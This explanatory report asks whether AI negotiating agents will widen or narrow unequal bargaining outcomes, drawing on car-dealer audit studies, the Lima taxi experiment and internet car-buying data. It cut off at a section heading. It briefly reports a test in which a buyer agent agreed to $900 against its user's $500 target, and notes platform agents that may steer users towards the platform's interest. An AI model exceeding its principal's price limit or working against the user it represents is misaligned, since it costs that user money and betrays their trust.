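# Will AI negotiating agents widen or narrow unequal bargaining outcomes?

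## How bargaining produces unequal prices, and where an AI agent enters

In price bargaining, a buyer and a seller settle a price between themselves, instead of the seller posting a price that the buyer can take or leave. Most shops in North America post prices, but people still haggle over cars and houses, job applicants negotiate their pay, and hospitals negotiate with their equipment suppliers. When prices are negotiated, two buyers can pay different amounts for the same thing. Chandra, Gulati and Sallee (2017), in *Who Loses When Prices Are Negotiated?*, examined about 9.5 million new-car sales in the United States between 2002 and 2006 and compared buyers of the same model and trim in the same state. The dealer's margin at the 75th percentile was almost $1,200 higher than at the 25th, a gap about as large as the average margin.

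Since 2025, researchers have let AI agents built on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, negotiate and close deals for cars, phones and second-hand belongings. It is hard to predict whether such agents will widen or narrow the differences in people's bargaining outcomes, because those differences have several causes. An agent could haggle equally hard for a shy buyer and a bold one, but it also works from what its user tells it and runs on whichever model the user has. The other party may have an agent too, perhaps one with information about the user.

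### Reservation prices and shares

Every negotiated price falls between the seller's reservation price, which is the lowest she would accept, and the buyer's, which is the highest he would pay. Each reservation price depends heavily on the party's outside option, meaning what that party gets if the negotiation fails. A buyer may think a car is worth $25,000, but if another dealer will sell him the same car for $22,000, he has no reason to pay more than $22,000 here, plus whatever avoiding the extra trip is worth to him. The difference between the two reservation prices is the surplus, which the agreed price divides between buyer and seller. The fraction each party gets is its bargaining share.

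Write s for the seller's reservation price, b for the buyer's, and β for the buyer's share, a number between 0 and 1. The price is then

p = s + (1 − β)(b − s)

The price is the seller's minimum when β = 1 and the buyer's maximum when β = 0. The formula follows from a weighted version of the bargaining solution that John Nash published in 1950. In this version, the parties agree on the price p that maximises (b − p)^β × (p − s)^(1 − β), the product of their gains with each gain raised to a power that represents bargaining strength. At the maximum, β(p − s) = (1 − β)(b − p), and solving for p gives the formula above.

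Suppose a dealer would sell a car for as little as $20,000. Anna's reservation price, the most she would pay, is $22,000, and she captures half the surplus, so she pays 20,000 + 0.5 × 2,000 = $21,000. Ben's reservation price is $23,000 and he captures only 0.4 of the surplus, so he pays 20,000 + 0.6 × 3,000 = $21,800. With Anna's share and his own reservation price, Ben would have paid $21,500. So $500 of the $800 difference comes from his higher reservation price and $300 from his smaller share. (If we change the share first, $600 comes from the reservation price and $200 from the share, because a smaller share costs more when the surplus is larger.) Ben could pay less either by getting a quote from another dealer, which could lower his reservation price, or by learning to haggle, which could increase his share.

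How much each cause matters varies from market to market. For coronary stents, the small metal tubes that hold arteries open, the share of the gains each side gets matters most. Grennan's *Bargaining Ability and Competitive Advantage* (2014) uses the prices and quantities of stents at 96 American hospitals from 2004 to 2007 to estimate the suppliers' costs, each hospital's willingness to pay and the effect of rival products. These estimates determine only a range for the price. Where hospitals ended up within their range accounted for 79% of the variation in what they paid for the same stent from the same supplier. Grennan calls this bargaining ability and finds signs that firms learn it over time. But it covers everything the rest of the model leaves unexplained, so it includes knowledge and beliefs as well as skill.

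The car data do not allow even that separation. A group may pay more because its members have a weak bargaining position, for instance if they seldom collect quotes from rival dealers, or because they bargain poorly from a sound position. Chandra and colleagues point out that their results are consistent with either explanation.

### What the seller believes

The formula assumes that both parties know both reservation prices. But Larsen and Zhang (2021) point out in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information* that real negotiators do not know what the other side would accept. A dealer has to guess b, and the guess affects the price.

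Suppose the dealer wrongly believes that Anna, like Ben, would pay $23,000. The dealer then expects a $3,000 surplus and holds out for an even split, at a price of $21,500. Anna would rather pay that than go without the car, so she may well give in, and the dealer's mistake costs her $500. If the dealer instead thinks she would pay $25,000 and holds out for $22,500, she walks away, and they lose the $2,000 surplus they could have shared.

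Taxi passengers in Lima haggle over each fare before they get in. In *Gender differences in bargaining outcomes*, Castillo, Petrie and colleagues (2013) trained men and women to use one script, in which the passenger answers every price by repeating the same maximum offer. Drivers quoted men higher opening fares, charged them higher final fares and refused them more often. Drivers could have pressed men harder because they thought men would pay more, but they could also have preferred women as passengers or resented tough bargaining from another man.

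To tell these explanations apart, the researchers used a local habit: a second taxi often queues behind one that is already negotiating. The passenger asked the first driver for a price, visibly turned him down, and then ran the script on the second driver, who had just watched this person refuse a ride and could infer a low willingness to pay. At the second taxi the gender difference vanished. Men now got lower opening fares and fewer refusals than at the first taxi, while women's treatment stayed the same. Economists call the drivers' behaviour statistical discrimination, which means treating a person by what one believes about the average or spread of their group. It needs no hostility, and in Lima one piece of information about the individual was enough to end it. (Testers who followed one script at Chicago car dealers met differences that ran the other way, against women and minorities.)

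Buyers also have to guess the dealer's reservation price, and it helps to know the invoice price, which is roughly what the dealer paid for the car. Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso (2005), in *How the Internet Lowers Prices*, matched survey answers to 1,500 car purchases in California. Buyers who disliked bargaining paid 1.5% less if they had gathered information on the car they eventually bought, while those who liked bargaining gained nothing from the information. The comparison relies on survey controls, and buyers who gather information may differ in other ways from those who don't. Still, it suggests that information can partly make up for a dislike of bargaining, and software can easily supply it.

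### Spread, group gap and side gap

People who ask whether agents will make bargaining more equal may mean different things by "equal". The spread is how much outcomes vary among individuals who bargain over the same thing. The group gap is the difference in average outcomes between groups, such as men and women. The side gap concerns how buyers and sellers, each taken as a whole, divide the surplus.

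These can move in opposite directions. For example, two women and two men might each buy the same model of car. All four would pay up to $22,000, and the dealer would accept as little as $20,000.

| | Women pay | Men pay | Spread (highest minus lowest) | Group gap | Buyers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four haggle in person | $21,000 and $21,400 | $20,600 and $21,000 | $800 | $400 | 50% |
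| Their agents bargain better for the men | $21,250 each | $20,750 each | $500 | $500 | 50% |
| All use the same agent, against a stronger seller agent | $21,500 each | $21,500 each | $0 | $0 | 25% |

When the agents bargain better for the men, the overall spread in prices narrows because differences within each group disappear, but the gap between women and men grows. When all four buyers use the same agent against a stronger one, they all pay the same price, which is higher than any of them paid before.

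In real data too, the average gap between groups does not capture the full spread of prices. Goldberg (1996) found in an American household survey that dealers' average and median markups on new cars did not vary by race or gender, but that markups varied more among minority buyers. Members of a group can therefore run a larger risk of a bad deal even when the group's average markup is no higher. In the sales that Chandra and colleagues studied, age and gender explain at least 20% of the price differences, a large share for two traits. Older women did worst, while young women did no worse than men of their own age. Closing the gap entirely could still leave considerable price differences among people of the same age and gender.

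How buyers and sellers divide the gains from a deal depends partly on competition. Larsen and Zhang studied the wholesale auctions where used-car dealers buy their stock, and measured each party's gains on a scale where 0% is what it would get if the other side could name one take-it-or-leave-it price, and 100% is what it would get if it could name that price itself. Dealers reached 64% and sellers 62%. (The figures can add up to more than 100% because a party that names a single price also loses some deals.) When the seller was a car manufacturer, it reached over 90% and the dealers 4%, at least partly because more dealers compete at those sales. That division would have been the same even if all the dealers had done equally well.

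### What a negotiating agent consists of

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) defines AI agents as autonomous systems that perceive, reason and act on behalf of human principals. The principal is the person or firm the agent negotiates for. Besides the model, a negotiating agent needs instructions, some data about the principal, and authority to commit the principal to a deal.

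*Project Deal* (2026), an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had all of these. Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted to bargain. The answers went into written instructions for each person's agent. Each agent then had $100 to spend and closed deals without asking that person for approval.

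In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) wrote the agents' instructions themselves instead of using human principals. The buyer agent was given the product's features, its retail price and a budget. It was told to seek the lowest possible price and refuse anything over budget, and advised not to reveal the budget unless necessary. The seller agent was also given the wholesale cost and told not to sell below it. In the formula, the buyer's budget and the seller's cost serve as reservation prices, and the negotiation determines β.

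An agent could change the reservation price by finding better outside options. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to collect and compare many quotes at once, with far less effort than a human, and every better quote lowers the buyer's reservation price, b. An agent can also get the limit wrong. If it has authority to commit, the price it will accept replaces the principal's reservation price. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) recounts a case from the tests by Zhu and colleagues in which the buyer hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone and the agent agreed to pay $900.

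The bargaining share depends on skill and patience. Classic bargaining models assume that people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. An agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start months early, bargain with many sellers in parallel and keep going for longer. Agents also seem able to negotiate skilfully. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had spent a semester learning to negotiate. But the instructions an agent receives can undo some of this advantage. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyer agents with high budgets gave in more readily than those with low budgets, although both were told to get the lowest possible price. A user who sets a generous ceiling to be safe may therefore pay more.

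An agent could give the seller less information about the buyer or more. A buyer agent that bargains in writing can hide its user's face, voice and name, which carry the cues that taxi drivers and car dealers act on. But the agent also has the user's budget and preferences, and it may reveal them. If the seller's side has data on the buyer, it can also set a price for that individual, which is known as personalised pricing. This makes the seller's guess about b, the buyer's willingness to pay, more accurate. That would help Anna, whose b the dealer overestimated, and hurt anyone whose b a dealer would have underestimated.

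It therefore matters whose agent it is. Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues (2025) picture a market in which every consumer has an assistant agent (a buyer agent) and every business has service agents (seller agents). Car dealers bargain every day, while a household buys a car once in several years, so a buyer agent has more inexperience to make up for. A seller agent mainly adds scale and data to the dealer's existing advantage. But an agent that talks to the buyer does not always work for the buyer. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform provides to its visitors. Bowling-shoe agents need little setup and have better access to the platform's data, but they may steer people towards whatever suits the platform.

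Agents also differ in how much they leave to the human. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) divides the work in three ways: the AI proposes and the human decides, the human proposes and the AI critiques, or the AI decides and the human observes. When the AI only advises, the person still has to name an uncomfortable number and stick to it, and the seller still sees and hears them. The person's nerves and the seller's prejudice can therefore still affect the outcome. An agent that acts negotiates in the person's place, but the person may learn of a bad deal only after it is done.

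### Equalise, pass on, or depend

Optimists expect agents to reduce differences in skill and information between the two sides. Someone who buys a home once a decade faces professionals who deal in homes daily. Shahidi and colleagues argue that an agent with the experience of millions of transactions could give every user "the negotiating power of a frequent transactor", but they are much less sure who would keep the gains once most buyers have an agent.

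Imas, Lee and Misra (2026), in *Agentic Interactions*, take the opposite view, that agents inherit human differences and may amplify them. People write the instructions, which can't cover every contingency, so the writer's traits and abilities affect how the agent bargains. Jiaxin Pei, who co-wrote *The Automated but Risky Game*, worries instead about differences between the models. He told Stanford HAI that stronger agents can exploit weaker ones, which would open a gap between people whose agents run on better and worse models.

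Both camps could be right, since agents may enlarge the surplus and divide it less evenly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* that more capable agents raised the joint gains and also extracted more from weaker opponents. They studied more than 5,000 games of dividing items, negotiating treaties and setting shared budgets.

A third group focuses on how agents are deployed and does not predict whether they will widen or narrow the gap. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic Inequality* that the result depends on who can get an agent, how good it is and how many each person or firm can run. Widely available consumer agents could compare prices and flag deceptive ones, while premium tiers could reserve the best bargaining for those who pay. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between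 agents would be worse than existing kinds, and says agents could reduce the power of online platforms over their users. It also lists remedies others have proposed, such as a baseline agent service and credentials that would let an agent deal only with agents of similar capability, but warns that a solution is unlikely to be easy.

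## Chicago car dealers who quoted different prices to identical bargainers

An AI agent that haggles for Black buyers or women should help if they pay more for cars because they haggle less, or less well, but it may not help if they pay more because dealers treat them differently. Sales records can seldom be used to tell which is the cause, since they contain the price but not the conversation that led to it.

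For *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (1995), Ayres and Siegelman sent people of different races and genders to new-car dealerships in the Chicago area, all with the same bargaining instructions. Economists call this an audit study, in which matched people who differ in one trait approach real sellers or employers in the same way, and researchers compare the responses. Researchers had already used audits to test for discrimination in housing and hiring. Matching car buyers is easier than matching job applicants, because an employer may have many reasons to prefer one applicant to another, while a dealer mainly needs to know that the customer will pay.

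### One script for everyone

The 38 testers were 18 white men, seven white women, eight Black women and five Black men. They worked in pairs that changed from visit to visit and always included a white man. Both members of a pair bargained for the same model at the same dealership, usually within a few days of each other. The researchers randomly chose the dealerships, which testers went to each one, and who went first. After dropping 98 visits that had no usable matching visit, they had 306 negotiations at 153 dealerships, covering nine car models.

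The testers were between 28 and 32 years old, had three or four years of education after high school and, in the researchers' judgement, were of average attractiveness. They wore similar "yuppie" sportswear and drove up in similar rented cars. If a salesperson asked, they all gave the same sort of job, such as systems analyst at a large bank, and an address in a prosperous neighbourhood. They volunteered that they would arrange their own financing, so the dealer did not have to worry about a buyer defaulting.

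In two days of training, the testers memorised the script, practised in mock negotiations and got used to long silences. They knew only that the research was about how sellers negotiate. Nobody told them it was about discrimination or that a second tester would visit the same dealer, because people who know what result a researcher expects can produce it without meaning to.

At the dealership, the tester chose a car and waited for a price, asking for one if five minutes passed without an offer. After another five minutes, the tester offered the dealer's cost for the car, as the researchers had estimated it from published price guides. This is roughly s, the dealer's reservation price, so every tester started from about the lowest price a dealer could accept without a loss. The offer also suggested that the tester had done some research. If the salesperson then lowered the price, the tester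 continued bargaining by one of two rules, depending on the dealership.

One rule was to split the difference, with each new offer halfway between the tester's last offer and the dealer's latest price. If the tester had offered $10,000 and the dealer came down to $12,000, the tester went up to $11,000. If the dealer then asked $11,600, the tester offered $11,300.

The other rule was a fixed concession, which ignored how far the dealer had moved. Each new offer closed a fifth of the distance between the tester's last offer and the sticker price:

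next offer = last offer + 0.2 × (sticker price − last offer)

On a car with a sticker price of $13,000, the tester first offered $10,000, then $10,600 and then $11,080, raising the offer by less each time.

Each negotiation ended when the dealer tried to accept an offer or refused to keep bargaining. The testers never bought a car. When a dealer said yes, they said they needed to think about it.

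### The dealers' offers

Because the cars had different prices, Ayres and Siegelman compared the profit the dealer would have made on each offer, meaning the price minus the estimated cost of the car.

| Testers | Negotiations | Profit on first offer | Profit on final offer | Dealer's concession | Final offer compared with white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 153 | $1,019 | $564 | $455 (45%) | |
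| White women | 53 | $1,127 | $657 | $471 (42%) | $92 more |
| Black women | 60 | $1,337 | $975 | $362 (27%) | $411 more |
| Black men | 40 | $1,954 | $1,665 | $289 (15%) | $1,101 more |

The differences for Black men and Black women are statistically significant, while the $92 for white women could easily be chance. Most of the gap was there from the start. Dealers opened $935 higher with Black men than with white men, before the tester had done much more than point at a car, so small differences in how well the testers followed the script can hardly explain it. Haggling then made the gap wider. White men got dealers to give up 45% of the profit in the first offer, and Black men 15%, although Black men started from the highest prices and so had the most to win back. (The differences in concessions are not statistically significant, which makes the opening gap the firmer result.)

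Some dealerships charge everyone more than others do. To take this out of the comparison, Ayres and Siegelman also estimated what economists call a fixed-effects model. For the visit of tester i in pair a,

profit(a, i) = constant + β(group) + μ(a) + ε(a, i)

Here β is the extra profit the dealer seeks from the tester's group compared with white men. μ covers everything the two visits have in common, such as an expensive dealership, and ε is random noise. Both members of a pair share the same μ, so subtracting the white man's figure from his partner's removes it and leaves β plus noise. For final offers, this gives $129 for white women, $405 for Black women and $1,061 for Black men, close to the raw differences. As a markup over the dealer's cost, these extra profits are 1.3, 3.7 and 9.0 percentage points.

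The white man got the better final offer in two-thirds of all pairs, and in 85% of those where his partner was a Black man, so a few extreme quotes do not explain the averages. When he did better, the average difference was almost $900, and when his partner did better, it was $167. In 43.5% of pairs, the dealer's opening offer to the white man was better than the final offer his partner got after around 40 minutes of haggling.

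The true gap may be somewhat larger than these figures because white men's negotiations more often stopped before reaching the dealer's limit. Dealers tried to accept an offer in 26% of the white men's negotiations and 15% of the others, and a dealer who accepts an offer might have gone lower.

An AI agent that haggles the same way for everyone would put its users in the position of the Chicago testers, who bargained identically by design. It would remove any part of the price gap that comes from differences in how users bargain. The part that comes from dealers treating buyers differently would remain, as long as dealers could tell or guess who the user was.

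Some bargaining rules carry the dealer's discrimination into the buyer's own offers. Suppose two testers have each offered $10,000, and a salesperson comes down to $12,000 for one and $13,000 for the other. If the testers split the difference, they answer with $11,000 and $11,500, so half of the $1,000 gap between the dealer's prices reappears in their offers. Castillo and colleagues make a related criticism of the scripts in earlier audits. When buyers keep conceding, the final price may still reflect the seller's opening price, and need not be the lowest the seller would take from that person, so their taxi passengers in Lima repeated a single offer. This suggests that an agent should base its offers on something outside the conversation, such as the dealer's cost or a rival quote.

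### Dislike or calculation

Economists distinguish two possible motives for charging a group more. One is animus, in which the seller, or someone the seller wants to please, dislikes dealing with the group, and the higher price compensates the seller for doing so. The other is statistical discrimination, in which the seller guesses the most a buyer will pay, which explained the taxi fares in Lima. An AI agent can correct a wrong guess by supplying a fact about its user, but this does little against dislike.

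Ayres and Siegelman had no experimental way to separate the two theories, so they checked whether the gaps varied as each would predict. If owners were the source of animus, Black testers should have done better at Black-owned dealerships. They did not, but the sample included only nine such dealerships, so this is weak evidence. If salespeople were the source, the gaps should have depended on the salesperson's race and sex. Almost a quarter of the salespeople were not white men, but again the gaps did not differ significantly.

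Salespeople also spent longer with the other testers (41 minutes) than with white men (36 minutes), and someone who dislikes a customer would presumably want to finish sooner. Ayres and Siegelman find it hard to believe that a salesperson would need $1,000 to make up for spending 45 minutes with a Black man. But this argument applies only to salespeople who dislike a customer's company. A salesperson who resents giving a Black customer a good deal would hold out for longer, which would prolong the negotiation.

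Dealers might also fear that white customers will stay away if they see Black customers in the showroom. If so, Black testers should have got better offers in Black neighbourhoods. Their final offers were an estimated $600 lower in an all-Black neighbourhood than in an all-white one, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out chance. Salespeople also made openly hostile remarks about race or gender in about 4% of the negotiations. Animus may therefore have played some part.

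Car salespeople call guessing what a customer will pay "qualifying the buyer". They look at the customer's clothes and present car, and ask questions. In Chicago, they asked testers who were not white men how they had got to the dealership more than two and a half times as often as they asked white men. From the answer, a salesperson can judge how easily the customer could drive to another dealership. Salespeople opened at the full sticker price with 29% of the testers who were not white men and 9% of the white men. Opening at that price would be a sensible way to look for customers who do not know that they can haggle. In a survey by the Consumer Federation of America from around that time, 61% of Black respondents believed that sticker prices were not negotiable, against 31% of white respondents.

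Salespeople also asked testers who were not white men to sign a purchase order more often than they asked white men (40% against 28%), and likewise to put down a deposit (38% against 26%). Ayres and Siegelman suggest that dealers may have made these requests because they expected these customers to dislike haggling more and give in sooner.

One finding does not fit the theory that dealers were estimating reservation prices. Few Black people lived in the Chicago suburbs, so a Black customer at a suburban dealership had clearly made an effort to shop around. Under that theory, suburban dealers should have quoted that customer a lower price, but they did not. Ayres and Siegelman conclude that statistical discrimination may explain the dealers' conduct better than animus, but that the data do not strongly support any single theory.

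*The Nature and Extent of Discrimination in the Marketplace* (List, 2004) looked for the motive behind discrimination in the sports card market, where collectors and dealers haggle face to face. Among more than 1,100 participants, minorities received worse opening and final offers, as in Chicago. List then had traders play the dictator game, in which one person decides alone how to divide a sum of money with another, to test for a dislike of minorities without any bargaining. The traders who discriminated in the market showed no such dislike in the game, and List attributes their offers to statistical discrimination.

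Castillo and colleagues are not fully convinced, because only 3% of List's negotiations ended in a trade, which suggests that his participants had little incentive to reach a deal. They also cite Bertrand and colleagues, who argue that discrimination can be unconscious and depend on stress and time pressure. A trader who treats everyone alike in a calm game might therefore not do so at a busy stall.

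### Why a poorer group can get a higher quote

Statistical discrimination could explain the Chicago prices even though Black and female consumers are on average poorer than white men, which should make them less able to pay a high price and give them more reason to compare dealers. People without good information, or without a car to reach the next dealership, may accept a higher price despite having less money. Ayres and Siegelman also make an argument that holds even if these consumers' average reservation price is lower than white men's.

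Suppose a car costs the dealer $20,000. Every customer in group A would pay up to $21,000. In group B, 70% would pay up to $20,300 and 30% would pay up to $22,000, so the average reservation price is $20,810, lower than in group A. The dealer cannot tell which members of group B would pay more and names one price for each group.

The dealer asks group A for $21,000 and makes $1,000 per customer. A price of $20,300 would sell to everyone in group B and make $300 per customer. A price of $22,000 would sell to only 30% of them but make 0.3 × $2,000 = $600 per customer. The dealer therefore quotes group B $1,000 more than group A, even though its members are willing to pay $190 less on average. The other 70% of group B are quoted a price they won't pay because the dealer can't tell them apart from the 30% who will.

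According to Ayres and Siegelman, some car dealerships may earn up to half of their profits from a tenth of their sales. They suggest that this is one reason dealers rarely switch to posted prices, because a dealer who did so would win some extra customers but lose the large profits from the few who now pay far too much. This concentration of profits also helps explain how the discrimination could survive in a city with plenty of rival dealerships.

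### Quotes and purchases

Siegelman had himself written, with the economist James Heckman, that audit pairs are not true experiments because researchers cannot assign race at random. Even closely matched testers of one race might have differed from the others in some way that dealers noticed. Ayres and Siegelman tested whether individual testers did consistently better or worse than others of the same race and gender, and found no sign of this in three of four analyses. But this test cannot detect a difference that a whole group shares.

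The group of Black men consisted of only five people. In the smaller pilot at Chicago dealerships discussed in Ayres (1995), Black women faced the highest markups, more than three times those of white men, while Black men's were more than twice those of white men. In the larger experiment, Black men fared much worse than Black women. White men did best in both, so there is stronger evidence that a race gap exists than for its exact size for any one group.

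An online experiment comes closer to ruling out the testers' behaviour as an explanation for the price gap. Ayres, Banaji and Jolls (2015), in *Race effects on eBay*, auctioned baseball cards photographed in either a dark-skinned or a light-skinned hand. Bidders never met or heard the seller. Cards in the dark-skinned hand sold for about 20% ($0.90) less. Pacific Standard's *The Effects of Race on eBay Auction Pricing* reports that there were 394 auctions and that the cards in Black hands were on average more valuable.

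Auctions involve no haggling, and the experiment does not show whether bidders disliked Black sellers or trusted them less. But it rules out demeanour as an explanation, which Ayres and colleagues concede is hard to do entirely in an audit with live testers like the one in Chicago. It also shows that trading at a distance does not protect sellers if the listing still carries a cue to their race. An agent that sells its user's belongings would have to check the photos for such cues.

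The Chicago prices were also only quotes, given to people who did not intend to buy. Goldberg (1996), in *Dealer Price Discrimination in New Car Purchases*, used prices people had actually paid. She compared buyers' discounts on 1,279 purchases in the US Consumer Expenditure Survey, allowing for the model of car, the region and the circumstances of the purchase. Being a first-time buyer, trading in an old car and taking the dealer's financing helped to explain the discount, but race and gender did not, at least on average.

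"On average" hides a good deal here. Minority men got discounts $275 smaller than white men, with a margin of error of about $520 either way. The survey therefore cannot rule out a gap of several hundred dollars, such as the one Black women met in Chicago, though a gap of $1,100 looks too large. White women's discounts were about $130 smaller than white men's, which is not statistically significant but almost exactly matches the fixed-effects estimate from the audit. (A much larger set of purchases from 1999 and 2000, which the next section takes up, did show minority buyers paying more on average.)

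Goldberg then looked beyond the average, at unusually small and large discounts. At the 10th percentile, where discounts were small, minority men's were $784 smaller than white men's. At the median the difference was only $49. At the 90th percentile, where discounts were large, minority men's were $453 larger, though this figure is less certain. The pattern for minority women was similar but weaker.

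This could reconcile the survey with the audit. If reservation prices vary more among minority buyers, dealers have reason to open high with all of them and come down for those who resist. In the example above, a dealer might ask everyone in group B for $22,000, sell at that price to the 30% who can pay it, and drop to $20,300 for the rest. Group B would then pay $20,810 on average, which is less than group A pays, but some of its members would pay $1,700 more than others. Testers who all follow one script would be quoted the high opening price, while a survey of average prices would show no disadvantage.

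Goldberg also objects to using a single script for groups that may bargain differently in real life. If Black buyers usually respond to a high opening price by bargaining harder, dealers will open high because they expect to come down, and a tester who concedes at a standard pace will end up with a price that few real Black buyers pay. Ayres and Siegelman accept that their results may not apply to ordinary customers, and that discrimination in real purchases could be larger or smaller than they measured. Purchase records are also incomplete, because they leave out everyone who heard a high quote and walked away.

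On Goldberg's account, an agent that never accepts an opening price would mostly help the minority buyers who now accept it and get the worst deals, which would narrow the price spread considerably. But the Chicago testers also rejected the opening price and countered at the dealer's cost, and dealers still gave Black men the smallest concessions.

### What the seller knows about the individual

If sellers are guessing, better information about the individual buyer should change their prices. *Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2017) tested this in a large field experiment in which callers asked car repair shops for quotes. Some callers seemed not to know what the repair should cost, while others mentioned a price, either correct or wrong. The shops quoted women higher prices than men when callers seemed uninformed, but the difference disappeared when callers mentioned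 a price.

However, shops quoted more to callers who mentioned a higher price, so a badly informed agent could treat men and women equally and get both a poor deal. Women who didn't know the going rate faced a higher opening price, but Busse and colleagues also found that shops were more willing to lower a quote when a woman asked than when a man did. An agent that always asks for a lower price would make use of that.

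Like a price, a credible threat to go elsewhere can reduce unequal treatment. Castillo and colleagues cite an experiment by Gneezy and colleagues in which sellers stopped treating disabled drivers differently once the drivers mentioned that they would look at other options. In their own experiment in Lima, taxi drivers treated men worse than women until they had seen the passenger turn down another taxi. Six men and six women conducted 1,090 negotiations on 30 routes. Drivers' opening fares were 0.22 soles (3.3%) higher for men, and the last fares they would accept were 0.32 soles (5.6%) higher. They refused men in 68.5% of negotiations and women in 55.3%. In another 488 negotiations, with a second taxi waiting, the first driver's opening fare was 0.30 soles higher for men, and the second driver's was 0.01 soles higher.

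There was still another possible explanation. Perhaps the drivers who pulled up first disliked male passengers, and the ones who queued behind did not. Castillo and colleagues ruled this out by looking at the time of day. At eight in the morning there are plenty of passengers, so a driver who dislikes men loses little by turning one away, and a gap caused by dislike should be largest. But men and women are then all hurrying to work and would pay similar fares, so a gap caused by drivers guessing what passengers would pay should be smallest.

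On the main commuter routes, the gap was close to zero at 8 a.m. and about 0.35 soles between 10 a.m. and noon. The increase is statistically clear only on routes that start in Miraflores, a business and residential district, but it is in the direction we would expect if the gap came from guessing.

Lima's taxi trade is an easy case for this kind of remedy. Anyone with a car can become a driver, and a day's work earns about the minimum wage, so few drivers can afford to turn down a fare out of dislike. Male and female passengers also take taxis often and know what a ride should cost. None of this holds for car dealers and their customers. Goldberg's objection to a single script is also less serious in Lima than in Chicago, because half of the passengers who haggle for more than one round already repeat a fixed offer, men about as often as women.

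The Chicago results are harder to reconcile with the idea that information is enough. All the testers showed that they were well informed by opening with an offer equal to the dealer's cost. White women's final prices were within about $100 of white men's, which agrees with what Busse and colleagues found on the telephone, but the gap between Black testers and white men grew during the negotiation. Dealers may be reluctant to abandon a high price once they have named it, in which case an agent should present its information before the dealer makes an offer. Animus may also have affected dealers' treatment of Black customers more than their treatment of white women. If so, an agent could do more for its user by keeping the user's race out of the negotiation than by proving how much the user knows.

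## An internet car-buying service that nearly removed the race gap

The testers in Chicago could show that they knew the dealer's cost, but only after the salesperson had seen them. By 1999, American car buyers could get a price without entering a showroom. A website called Autobytel passed their requests to dealers, who replied by phone or email. Autobytel is the closest historical precedent for an AI buyer agent because it gave ordinary buyers price information and made the first contact with the dealer for them.

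*Consumer Information and Price Discrimination* (Scott Morton, Zettelmeyer and Silva-Risso, 2001) examined whether the car-buying service Autobytel changed what Black, Hispanic and female buyers paid. The researchers matched records of 671,468 new-car purchases, made at 3,562 dealerships between January 1999 and February 2000, to Autobytel requests by address or phone number. About 3% of the buyers had used Autobytel for the car they bought.

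### From request to price

On the website, buyers could read about a car's features and look up its invoice price. They could then submit a free request with their name, address, contact details and the car they wanted. Autobytel sent it to the one dealer with exclusive rights to requests from the buyer's territory. A salesperson contacted the buyer with a price within 48 hours, and often much sooner. If they agreed on a price, the buyer only had to visit the dealership to collect the car.

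Autobytel urged its dealers to name a fixed price, but they were free to haggle. In a survey by the market research firm J.D. Power, 42% of dealerships said their first price left no room for negotiation. Another 42% said they offered a discount but left some room to negotiate, and most of the rest gave a discount only if the customer insisted.

*Cowboys or Cowards* (Zettelmeyer, Scott Morton and Silva-Risso, 2001) reports that dealers paid an average of $1,607 a month for the service. About 13% of requests led to a sale. If a dealer turned too few requests into sales, Autobytel could give the territory to another dealer. The paper therefore describes the service as bargaining, in a sense, for all its users. A customer acting alone can only walk away from a bad quote, but a dealer who gave Autobytel's customers bad quotes also risked losing all the later ones.

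The contracts also required each dealership to have a separate internet salesperson, whose pay was supposed to depend on the number of cars sold, not the profit from each. Dealers and Autobytel managers told the researchers that not everyone complied.

### Race and gender from names and addresses

The sales records did not include buyers' race or gender. A computer program guessed gender from first names, and Hispanic or Asian origin from surnames. Surnames do not identify Black Americans well, so Scott Morton and colleagues used the share of Black residents in the buyer's census block group, an area of about 1,100 people. Their premium for Black buyers is the estimated price difference between a buyer from an area with no Black residents and one from an area where everyone is Black.

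The surname method worked fairly well. In areas where most residents were Hispanic, the program classified 62% of buyers as Hispanic, compared with 2% in areas with no Hispanic residents. The neighbourhood method was cruder because it treated a Black buyer in a white suburb as almost certainly white. Comparing only areas that were more than 75% Black with areas that were less than 2% Black gave nearly the same premium, but this comparison can't separate the effect of being Black from that of living in a Black neighbourhood.

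The gender data had a different weakness because the records listed only the first owner. A car registered to "Mary and John Doe" counted as Mary's purchase even if John had negotiated the price.

### What buyers paid without the service

For identical cars, Black buyers paid 2.0% more than white buyers ($460) and Hispanic buyers paid 2.3% more ($530). The premium for the two groups combined was about 2.1%, or almost $500. Dealers charged $1,700 over invoice on average, so minority buyers paid a markup nearly 30% higher. Women paid 0.2% more than men in the full data. The researchers prefer an estimate of 0.43% ($98), from 5,335 sales of small cars, which women more often buy alone. There was no gender difference for minivans, which couples often buy together.

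Scott Morton and colleagues confirm Goldberg's finding that prices vary more among minority buyers. Black buyers paid 0.7% more than white buyers at the 10th percentile of prices (the good deals) and 2.5% more at the 90th. Unlike in Goldberg's data, they did worse even among the good deals. An agent that only protected people from the worst prices would therefore have narrowed the spread in prices but closed only part of the gap between groups.

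Some of the premium reflects other differences between buyers. When the researchers controlled for the income, education, occupations and house values of the buyer's neighbourhood, it fell to 1.5% for Black buyers and 1.1% for Hispanic buyers. People without a car find it harder to get between dealerships, so the researchers also treated a trade-in as a sign that a buyer could shop around. Among buyers with a trade-in, the premiums were 0.8% and 0.6%. On this basis, Scott Morton and colleagues attribute about 65% of the original premium to income, education and the time and trouble of comparing sellers.

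But that figure applies only to buyers with a trade-in, who made up 40% of all buyers. Black buyers without a trade-in still paid 1.9% more than comparable white buyers. The pattern does fit what happened in Chicago, where salespeople were especially keen to know how Black and female customers had got to the dealership.

Other explanations accounted for less of the premium. It was only slightly smaller among buyers who did not borrow through the dealer, so fear of bad credit can't explain much of it. It was also nearly the same when the researchers compared customers of the same dealership, so minority buyers were not simply using more expensive dealers.

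### What buyers paid with it

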